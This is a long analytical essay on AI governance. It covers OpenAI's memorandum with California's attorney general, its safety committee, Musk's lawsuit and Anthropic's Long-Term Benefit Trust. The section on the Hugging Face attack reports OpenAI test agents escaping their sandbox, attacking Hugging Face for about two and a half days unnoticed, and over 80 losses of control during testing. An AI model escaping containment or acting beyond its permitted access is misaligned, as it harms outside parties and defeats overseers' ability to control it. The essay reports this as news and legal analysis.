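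Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from the company's board but lets him attend all its meetings and receive everything its directors receive. The other members may sit on both boards, so they may owe duties to stockholders while voting on a release.

Outsiders can't tell how far the approval right extends. The memorandum describes it as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so if the committee had previously approved only major releases, OpenAI could argue that the right covers nothing else. The September 2024 resolution that would help define that practice was still unpublished when Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025. OpenAI has to send the new contract to the attorney general but doesn't have to publish it.

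### What the state can do about a change or a breach

The nonprofit controls the company through its Class N common stock, which carries the sole power to appoint directors. Paragraph 7 requires the nonprofit's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells itself or its material assets, or issues other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for Class B shares.

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

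He can't veto any of these. To stop one, he would have to persuade a judge within 21 days that the nonprofit's directors were about to breach their charitable duties. Jennings needed more than a year to review the recapitalization. Paragraph 20 helps him, because he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and a notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed. In a hard case, he would probably start by arguing that the notice was incomplete and the 21 days had not begun.

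Some important decisions fall outside the four triggers. The nonprofit could approve a sale of material assets without telling the state, provided control didn't change. The April 2026 amendment that ended the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract fits none of the triggers. Repealing the safety rule in paragraph 8 arguably doesn't either, since the rule governs how directors decide and isn't part of the mission. A repeal would breach the memorandum, but the state might find out only afterwards. Paragraph 11 requires "advance notice" of changes to the SSC's authority but doesn't specify how many days. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary uses a similarly open phrase, "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance".

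Paragraph 2 contains the weakest of the main terms. The nonprofit keeps control "so long as" it holds the Class N stock, and its board can decide to give up that stock. Doing so would almost certainly count as a change of control, so the attorney general would get three weeks' notice. If he failed to stop it, the nonprofit would lose both its power to appoint directors and its approval rights. The promises about the SSC don't depend on the stock, but the committee would then have to enforce a contract against a company whose board it could no longer replace.

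OpenAI made a valuable concession on where the state can sue, after its lawyers had reserved the right to dispute California's role. Under paragraph 24, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes about the memorandum, and both sides consent to its jurisdiction. Paragraph 27 is almost as useful, because under it the memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing.

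The memorandum states no penalty for a breach. Damages would be hard to calculate, since the state loses no money when a committee fails to meet. In practice, Bonta would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply, and OpenAI would risk a fine only if it disobeyed. Both sides can also agree to end or replace the memorandum, which doesn't require them to consult the public first. California elects its attorney general, so a successor who took no part in the negotiations could agree to either.

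### The duties of the first year

The firmest deadline was 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization closed. By then, a second nonprofit director, in addition to the SSC's chair, had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks early, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In its announcement, the Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the two states.

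From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and became a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and any matters involving OpenAI. When he joined the Foundation, he wrote in a post that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The post appears in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

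This commitment was *kept*, though California's wording leaves a small ambiguity. Paragraph 14 refers to "at least one current NFP director", which on a literal reading means someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. Delaware asked only for two directors who did not serve on the company's board, and Christiano and Kolter plainly satisfy that. An attorney general would have little reason to press the stricter reading. OpenAI could have complied more easily by moving a friendly director off the company's board, but it appointed a critic at an awkward moment instead.

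The other directors appointed in 2026, by contrast, joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the bank BNY, did so in July. The memorandum allows directors to serve on both boards.

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its "progress toward its mission". This goes well beyond what Delaware requires of a PBC and is a gain for the public. But the memorandum sets no format, measures or outside auditor, so OpenAI could publish a brochure about scientific discoveries and claim to have complied. It would be wrong to say that OpenAI met or missed this duty in the first year without identifying a document that it presents as the report and assessing whether that document demonstrates progress.

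Paragraph 18 requires members of a nonprofit board committee to be available to the attorney general's office twice a year and senior company executives to be available every quarter, for a total of six occasions in the first year. The meetings happen only if the state takes up the offer. Neither side has to announce a meeting or publish what happened at it, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether the office asked searching questions or whether the meetings took place at all. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information about its operations", a duty that became relevant in the autumn of 2026.

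The commitment on teenagers, in paragraph 12, is looser still. OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teens and others, but the paragraph sets no standard for the result. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots, including harm to children, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would continue to improve them. Those efforts would probably satisfy paragraph 12 even if the other states won their lawsuits.

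Critics have also accused OpenAI of weakening its mission. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Whether the removal was a breach depends on which document the word came from. Paragraph 3 preserves the mission "as currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and does not mention summaries that OpenAI writes elsewhere. The day after the signing, Delaware still described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

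The law scholar Jesse Fried told Gioino that the missing word was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. He is probably right about the legal effect, since a director who wants to delay a release can rely on paragraph 8 and the SSC's powers whether or not a summary of the mission includes the word. Paragraph 3 fixes the nonprofit's mission only "as of the Recapitalization", so the protection against later changes comes mainly from the requirements that the company's mission be identical to the nonprofit's and that there be 21 days' notice before the company's mission changes.

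### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. AI agents running on the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it discovered its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

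The SSC's best-known power, halting a release, couldn't have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing. The committee's oversight also covers "model development and deployment", so it could have examined the sandbox beforehand and demanded a better one. But it depends on the company for information. Kolter receives what the company's directors receive, and if the staff had missed the escape, the directors would have had no report of it to pass on to him.

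Bonta makes the more serious allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. If staff saw those signs, it matters a great deal whether anyone told the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 11 September, according to Сизов, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

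Bonta acted fairly quickly. He told POLITICO that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity. On 16 November, four months after the attack, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court. By comparison, Jennings had taken nearly eleven months to open a review after the crisis over Altman's dismissal.

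Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and the opening pages of his complaint don't mention it. Bonta wants injunctions, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

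These claims suited him better than the memorandum would have. To enforce the memorandum, he would have had to show that the nonprofit had failed to give the SSC its approval right (paragraph 9) or that its directors had neglected their duties (paragraph 5), and much of the evidence would have been in confidential board papers. Under the unfair competition law, he can base his case directly on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did. That law also provides penalties, which the memorandum does not.

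The penalties may not be large. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties for 80 violations by two defendants would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Counting each misleading statement, or each person it misled, could produce a much larger total. The injunctions would still matter more, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models. Any penalty on the Foundation would also come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

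The general law against unfair business practices applies to every company in California, so Bonta could have brought these claims even if he had never negotiated with OpenAI. Officials without his special position have been asking similar questions. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, have demanded information about the attack, and that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies. The memorandum may have helped Bonta in ways that outsiders can't see, for example by giving him regular contact with executives, but his strongest public action against OpenAI so far hasn't needed it.

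The dispute over information bears more directly on the memorandum. Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to provide timely information about its operations. OpenAI could reply that paragraph 18 covers preparation for scheduled meetings and doesn't require it to hand over everything in a law-enforcement inquiry. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack.

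Pusateri also objects that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point about incentives, since OpenAI supplied the figure of 80, and a company that expects its disclosures to appear in a complaint has a reason to count less carefully. Bonta would answer that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set of incidents, so the state can't tell what the 80 were. No court has ruled on these arguments.

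Bonta's suit is some evidence that he wants OpenAI to keep its promises, because California had good reasons to go easy on the company. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. But Bonta may also gain politically from confronting a company that voters have begun to fear.

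### Paused training and a shelved model

OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that a strong safety committee might have forced on it. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that safety concerns had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

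Under paragraph 8, the company's board could not lawfully have treated lost sales as a reason against shelving the model. If management wanted to release it and the SSC refused, the nonprofit's control worked as the attorneys general intended. If management withdrew the model on its own, the episode is evidence of management's good judgment but not much evidence about the committee. Management may also have withdrawn it because it expected the committee to refuse, in which case the committee's power had an effect without being used. News of the cancellation is consistent with all three. Minutes or a statement from the committee would show which one happened, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish either.

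The pauses are even harder to attribute to the committee, because its express power is to halt releases rather than training. The committee might have ordered them under its approval right, if "current practice" in 2025 included approving training runs.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, at the start of September, less than two months after the attack. Сизов reports that the SSC has the final say on such releases, so the committee either approved this one or chose not to stop it. It may have had good reasons. A public release includes safeguards that OpenAI removes during some internal tests, so a released model can be safer than the same model was in those tests.

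The SSC's power to overrule the company is best classed as *untested* until evidence of the committee's reasoning appears. The shelved release is the case most likely to change that assessment.

### Preparing for a share listing

OpenAI will probably sell shares to the public, and that could put more pressure on the memorandum than any incident so far. On the day the recapitalization closed, Altman called a listing "the most likely path", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. When Vélez and Vince joined the boards in July 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported a possible debut in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the listing could come as early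 as late 2026 and that Vince would chair the audit committee.

A listing by itself doesn't trigger the 21 days' notice. The nonprofit would keep its Class N stock. New investors would get no vote on appointing directors, but they would share the stockholders' power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Paragraph 2 doesn't rule this out, because only the nonprofit's power to appoint directors is described there as "sole".

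Dilution would make that vote easier to win. The nonprofit holds 26% of the stock, so the holders of the other 74% need about 90% of their own shares to agree (66.7 ÷ 74). If new shares reduced the nonprofit's stake to 15%, the other holders would need about 78% (66.7 ÷ 85). Both levels would be hard to reach, but large funds often vote alike when they think a board is losing them money.

Going public would also let more shareholders try to enforce the mission. Shareholders now need to own 2% of the company, worth about $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation, to sue over the directors' balancing duty. After a listing, they would need only $2 million in stock, which a small fund or a group of former employees could afford.

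Fried told Gioino that if the structure prevented a listing at a reasonable valuation, it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 memorandum. Paragraph 27 allows changes if both sides consent. OpenAI would again need something from the two states by a certain date, which gave them their leverage in 2025, so they could ask for better terms as easily as make concessions. A settlement of Bonta's lawsuit would be an obvious time to negotiate changes.

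### Whether the nonprofit's control is illusory

A year after Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", part of his criticism holds up better than the rest.

The safeguards for independence are weak. The two boards overlap heavily. Under paragraph 15, the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent, and Not For Private Gain objects that some of them have ties to OpenAI through other businesses. Paragraph 21 requires yearly training to remind directors who sit on both boards which duties apply. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide that training, so an employee of the business helps teach directors when to disregard its interests.

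The committee's resources are another weak point. *Not For Private Gain* argues that part-time directors can't supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and expert consultants. The Foundation began to look more like a working organization in 2026, when it hired a chief financial officer and a head of life sciences, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved there to lead work on AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion*. The planned $1 billion of spending over a year is less than 1% of the roughly $130 billion its stake was worth at the recapitalization. Most of this concerns philanthropy, however, which doesn't show that the Foundation would refuse its subsidiary anything.

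Contrary to Weissman, the nonprofit has legal powers that an ordinary corporate foundation lacks. It alone appoints the company's directors, its SSC can stop a release, and two attorneys general can challenge its directors for misusing either power. Christiano's appointment also made the SSC more likely to disagree with management. Bonta's complaint quotes a warning, which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees, of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The wording closely matches Christiano's September post, so the state appears to be using an SSC member's opinion in its case against the Foundation he helps to direct.

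Fried criticizes the same structure for the opposite reason. He thinks the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and that a future board could badly damage investors. He expects the current directors to do nothing "crazy" in the near term because, by his account, Altman picked them. Fried and Weissman disagree less than they seem to. The directors have a great deal of legal power, but most of them have little inclination to use it against the company they also help run. Their powers are therefore real, though "illusory" may be a fair description of how the present directors will use them.

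The SSC's own records should contain better evidence. Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to require the committee to write down its reasons when it makes each important safety decision, and Bonta could ask for that at one of his regular meetings. His lawsuit may produce evidence sooner. Both the Foundation and the company are defendants, and if the case survives OpenAI's early motions, the state can demand internal documents about what the committee knew of the escaped agents and what it did next.

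## Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding promises

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued to enforce promises that he said came with the money. The attorneys general had let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in return for new conditions, but Musk asked a court to undo it. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

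### What the founders promised

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes the most formal version of the promises, which is in OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation. The certificate committed the nonprofit to charitable or educational purposes and ruled out "the private gain of any person". It also promised to "seek to open source" the technology, meaning publish it for anyone to use and modify, but only "when applicable", which left OpenAI a lot of discretion.

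OpenAI publicly described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and Microsoft copied the phrase into a slide deck in August 2016. The January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published on FindLaw, cites the deck among its evidence and gives the fullest account of the dispute before trial.

Musk's case depended mostly on private messages. In June 2015 Sam Altman emailed him a plan for a nonprofit whose technology would serve "the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." When Altman asked for $30 million over five years, Musk answered that they had to discuss governance first because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

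Nobody turned these messages into a gift agreement, though a page of signed conditions would have prevented much of the later argument. Musk paid $5 million a quarter until 2017 and another $12.7 million for OpenAI's offices, with the last payment in September 2020. The 2025 order gives a higher total of more than $44 million.

### The quarrel over a for-profit arm

By 2017 the founders believed that AGI would need more money than donors could supply. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to favor a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve "as its cash cow". In September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment" to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for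 Musk.

Brockman's private notes from that November, which came out during the lawsuit, are the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. He wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A "b-corp" is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also thought it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. The notes show that he knew the assurances might prove false, but not that there was a settled plan, since he also wrote that it wasn't clear how they would get to a for-profit company.

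Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. OpenAI's representative testified that investors could collect profits "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit received the excess. A July 2019 contract gave Microsoft exclusive commercial rights to one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it.

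Altman had kept Musk partly informed. He sent a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, with a note that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". Musk didn't reply to either, though he later asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. There is no evidence that Altman told him the size of the cap or how much OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit.

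### The claims

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August. By November he had 26 claims, and Zilis and xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, had joined him as plaintiffs. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the case to address the founding promises first and most of the competition claims later.

Musk could pursue the same complaint through several legal claims. A contract claim required an agreement between him and OpenAI, which a court can infer from the parties' conduct. A charitable trust claim required a gift for a specific purpose, which OpenAI then had to respect. An unjust enrichment claim required no contract, only that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit he gave it. In October 2025 the judge made him choose between the implied contract and unjust enrichment claims, and he dropped the contract claim.

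| Claim | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing by directors | OpenAI's side | Judge dismissed it in March 2025, for lack of standing |
| Implied contract | OpenAI's side | Musk gave it up in October 2025 |
| Interference with that contract | Microsoft | Judge rejected it in January 2026 |
| Fraud | OpenAI's side | Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
| Charitable trust | OpenAI's side | Jury found it too late in May 2026 |
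| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI's side | Jury found it too late in May 2026 |
| Helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties | Microsoft | Judge dismissed it after the verdict |
| Antitrust and unfair competition | Both | Still pending in August 2026 |

The surviving claim against Microsoft depended on what its executives knew. In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had stated in its contracts with Microsoft that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else. The judge thought the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

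### The 2025 injunction ruling

In late 2024 Musk asked the judge to freeze OpenAI's conversion until the case ended. He had to show that he would probably win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favored an order. She refused because she considered his chance of winning a "toss-up". The emails were "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered making it a for-profit company.

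The rest of her reasoning favored Musk, provided his gifts had created a trust. In that case, an injunction would benefit the public, and she saw nothing unfair in holding Altman and Brockman to their commitment not to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using public money, in the form of tax deductions, to fund a charity's conversion into a business causes irreparable harm. She offered an early trial on this claim alone because so much was at stake for the public.

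Lawyers interpreted the ruling differently. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, said it meant that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that the court needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School compared Musk to a parent who can't choose a grown child's career. She told Fortune (2025) that a donor can't stop a nonprofit from converting without a binding contract. Her comparison fits an ordinary gift, but California courts treat a gift made for a specific purpose differently.

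### Whether a donor can sue

Someone who merely hoped to benefit from OpenAI's mission couldn't have brought this case. Musk couldn't sue as a director either. The *Turner* decision lets California directors who lose their seats during a suit continue it, but Musk had left the board six years before he sued. His self-dealing claim failed because the statute reserves such claims for the attorney general, the corporation, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general authorizes to sue.

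Musk tried to get that authorization. When Bonta did not respond to a request to join as a plaintiff, Musk named him as a defendant. Bonta still hadn't answered when the judge ruled in March 2025, and he refused the authorization in April. Jennings had told the court about her own review but did not become a plaintiff.

Musk's remaining basis for suing was his position as a donor. American law traditionally gave donors no right to enforce a charitable trust. The second edition of the *Restatement of Trusts* (1959), a summary of the law that many courts follow, expressly excluded the settlor, the person who creates the trust, from those who could sue to enforce it. The third edition, whose provision on charitable trusts dates from 2012, includes the settlor. California had already moved in this direction. In 1964 its Supreme Court let people with a "special interest" in a charity sue, partly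 because the attorney general can't pursue every case. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over a gift to the University of California, Los Angeles, which had accepted money for a chair in heart and chest surgery and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the new rule on settlors. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because California courts treat the third edition as an update of the second. She held that Musk had standing both as a settlor and through his special interest.

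OpenAI also argued that Musk had given it nothing directly. He had paid through a charity that collected donations for OpenAI before it obtained tax-exempt status, and later through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund recommends which charities should receive the money, but the fund legally owns it. An appeals court had recently ruled that a donor couldn't sue his fund over its fees. The judge found Musk's case different because he was suing the charity that received the money, over conditions on a gift he had recommended. She wrote that ruling otherwise would have "significantly" reduced the enforcement of charitable trusts.

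The choice of state law may have mattered even more, because Delaware doesn't let donors sue. In a footnote, the judge applied California's statute because OpenAI had built up its assets and done most of its work there. The ruling is the closest a court has come to settling the dispute over California's authority, which Bonta and OpenAI's lawyers set aside in 2025. It involved a private plaintiff, but the same facts would help an attorney general.

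This judge read California law as letting a donor enforce a founding promise, though that reading does not bind other courts. The right is narrow because a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. Someone who sent OpenAI $100 in 2016 because they admired its mission would almost certainly have no claim. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for its general purposes. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The judge left that disagreement for the trial.

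### The trial

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, with the judge's agreement (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). He no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman meant to deceive him. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

Musk wanted more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). That sum is roughly 3,400 times what he gave, so it makes sense only as a recovery of what others had gained from the charity, not as compensation for his own loss.

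Musk's lawyers pointed to Brockman's stake in OpenAI, which they put at $30 billion, and to Altman's holdings of more than $1.65 billion in companies that had signed large deals with OpenAI, such as the chip maker Cerebras. They cited the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 as further evidence of dishonesty.

OpenAI replied that Musk's gifts were too general to create a trust, that it had spent the money years before, and that the nonprofit's stake was now worth roughly $200 billion. Law professors John Coates of Harvard and Daniel Hemel of New York University told the court they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The stake's value is a good answer to the charge that Altman and Brockman had emptied the charity, but a weaker one to the charge that they broke the conditions of a gift, because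 a charity can grow rich by doing something its donors forbade.

The former directors who testified included Musk, Sutskever and Zilis. Musk told the court, "I was a fool." Zilis, the mother of four of his children, sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. Her testimony showed that she had passed information about OpenAI to Musk after he left. That may have hurt him on timing, because having a close contact on the board made it harder to argue that he couldn't have known what the company was doing.

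The jury heard little about whether OpenAI was safe. The founders had agreed in 2015 that safety "should be a first-class requirement", but the conditions Musk claimed he had attached concerned openness and nonprofit status. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about safety and wouldn't let them answer jurors' questions about it. She said the trial was about an alleged breach of charitable trust, and that a trial over whether AI harms humanity might come another day.

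### A verdict on timing

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that both the trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim were filed too late. Under the verdict form, they were to stop there if they reached that finding, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary.

The time limit was three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. The period generally starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cutoffs for those claims as August 2021 and August 2022, respectively, and the cutoff for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added later, as November 2021.

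Musk testified that he did not understand the breach until late 2022, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. But he had known about the for-profit arm since 2019, and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Counting from his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024, would have moved the cutoff for the trust claim back only to February 2021, which was still after that remark.

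The jury was advisory because the remaining claims were for a judge to decide. Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its findings, but she adopted them immediately, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for them and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. She confirmed her decision in a written order on 20 May.

Musk can't use these claims to enforce the 2015 promises unless a higher court reverses the ruling. The ruling didn't decide whether his gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI's leaders breached it, or whether Microsoft helped them. It also doesn't limit the attorneys general, because it was based on what Musk knew and when.

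Both sides nevertheless made claims that the jury had not decided. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

Time limits on lawsuits are hard to apply to a promise that a company abandons gradually. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the business, and even the campaigners who petitioned Bonta in 2025 accepted that this structure had been lawful. If Musk had sued in 2019, a judge might well have found that OpenAI had done nothing wrong yet. By 2024 the change was obvious, but much of what he complained of was five years old.

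OpenAI can fairly reply that Musk could have sued without being certain of winning, and that Microsoft and many employees had relied on the new structure while he waited. To avoid Musk's problem, a donor would need a written agreement that required regular reports and defined a breach clearly enough to show when the time limit for suing begins.

OpenAI's 2015 promise to seek to open-source its technology lapsed in 2020, when OpenAI removed it from its certificate of incorporation. In 2025, OpenAI renegotiated its other 2015 promise, nonprofit control, with the two attorneys general and without Musk's consent. Whether OpenAI owed either promise to Musk personally remains undecided.

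### The appeal

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He ordinarily can't appeal until the whole case ends, and the competition claims are still pending, so on 19 May he asked the judge for an early final judgment on the first phase. According to Mondaq, by mid-August 2026 she hadn't granted it and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit that summer was in a separate suit about trade secrets.

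Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date the time limit expired is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings. An appeal also carries a risk for future donors, because OpenAI could defend its victory by arguing that Musk never had standing, and a higher court might agree.

### A competitor as enforcer

Musk founded xAI seventeen months before he filed the federal suit. He had earlier sought control of any for-profit arm of OpenAI, and in messages that came out at the trial, he and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. In February 2025, the week after his lawyers had urged the judge to stop OpenAI from transferring its assets, he bid $97.4 billion for them. The judge thought the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm, and during the trial she called the case "a gigantic irony", since Musk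 was building a for-profit company in the same field.

This objection is partly about hypocrisy, but the larger part is that a rival gains from anything that weakens OpenAI, whether or not it helps the charity. Removing Altman and unwinding the restructuring would have disrupted the company just before a planned share sale. Musk's request that the money go to the nonprofit makes it harder to say that he sued for damages, but a win would still have left OpenAI a weaker competitor.

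Musk's defenders can reply that probably no one else would have sued. The attorneys general had reached their own terms with OpenAI, and campaign groups could only write letters. Corporate law accepts self-interested plaintiffs, including stockholders who sue to protect the value of their shares. Musk could afford to fight two of the world's richest companies for two years, and he had emails that arguably gave him standing. His suit made OpenAI produce Brockman's notes and testify about the profit cap and the transfer of assets. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI later cited evidence from the trial when it asked Bonta to reopen the restructuring.

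The reply is convincing about information but less so about whether such a plaintiff will enforce the promise in time. Musk complained in public in 2020, when OpenAI had far less money and a court could have changed its course more easily. He sued only after ChatGPT had made the company far more valuable and he had started a competitor.

Musk's interests may also affect how the case ends. On 1 July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the whole dispute, including the competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. The talks are confidential, and Proctor has to report only whether they took place and whether they resolved the case. Musk could give up his appeal over the founding promises in return for a concession that helps xAI, much as OpenAI and Microsoft bargained away the AGI clause.

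## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Elon Musk never got his conditions for funding OpenAI into a signed agreement, but the co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built theirs into its stock. Since 2023 a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic has held special shares that let them choose some of its directors. In April 2026 the directors they had chosen became a majority of the board. One resigned the next month, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. In November Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq, on terms that gave seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

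The trustees can replace directors they chose if those directors neglect Anthropic's mission, without having to persuade a judge. The value of this right depends on whether the trustees would use it and on who could take it away first.

### Stock that elects directors

Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up their company as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

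Anthropic thought the public benefit corporation form was too weak on its own. In 2023 it explained that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Customers, employees and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with an AI company and can't charge it for the risks it creates, which Anthropic expected to be unusually large. A public benefit corporation's directors are allowed to weigh those risks, but nobody outside the company can make them do so.

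Anthropic created a stockholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to represent the public. After a funding round in 2023, it added a new class of shares, Class T, to its certificate of incorporation and gave all of them to the Trust. The shares carry no right to profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors, which would rise in steps to a majority. The Trust is a purpose trust whose purpose matches the company's, so the trustees' mandate is to ensure that Anthropic balances profit against its mission and the interests of the people it affects, not to pursue safety above all else.

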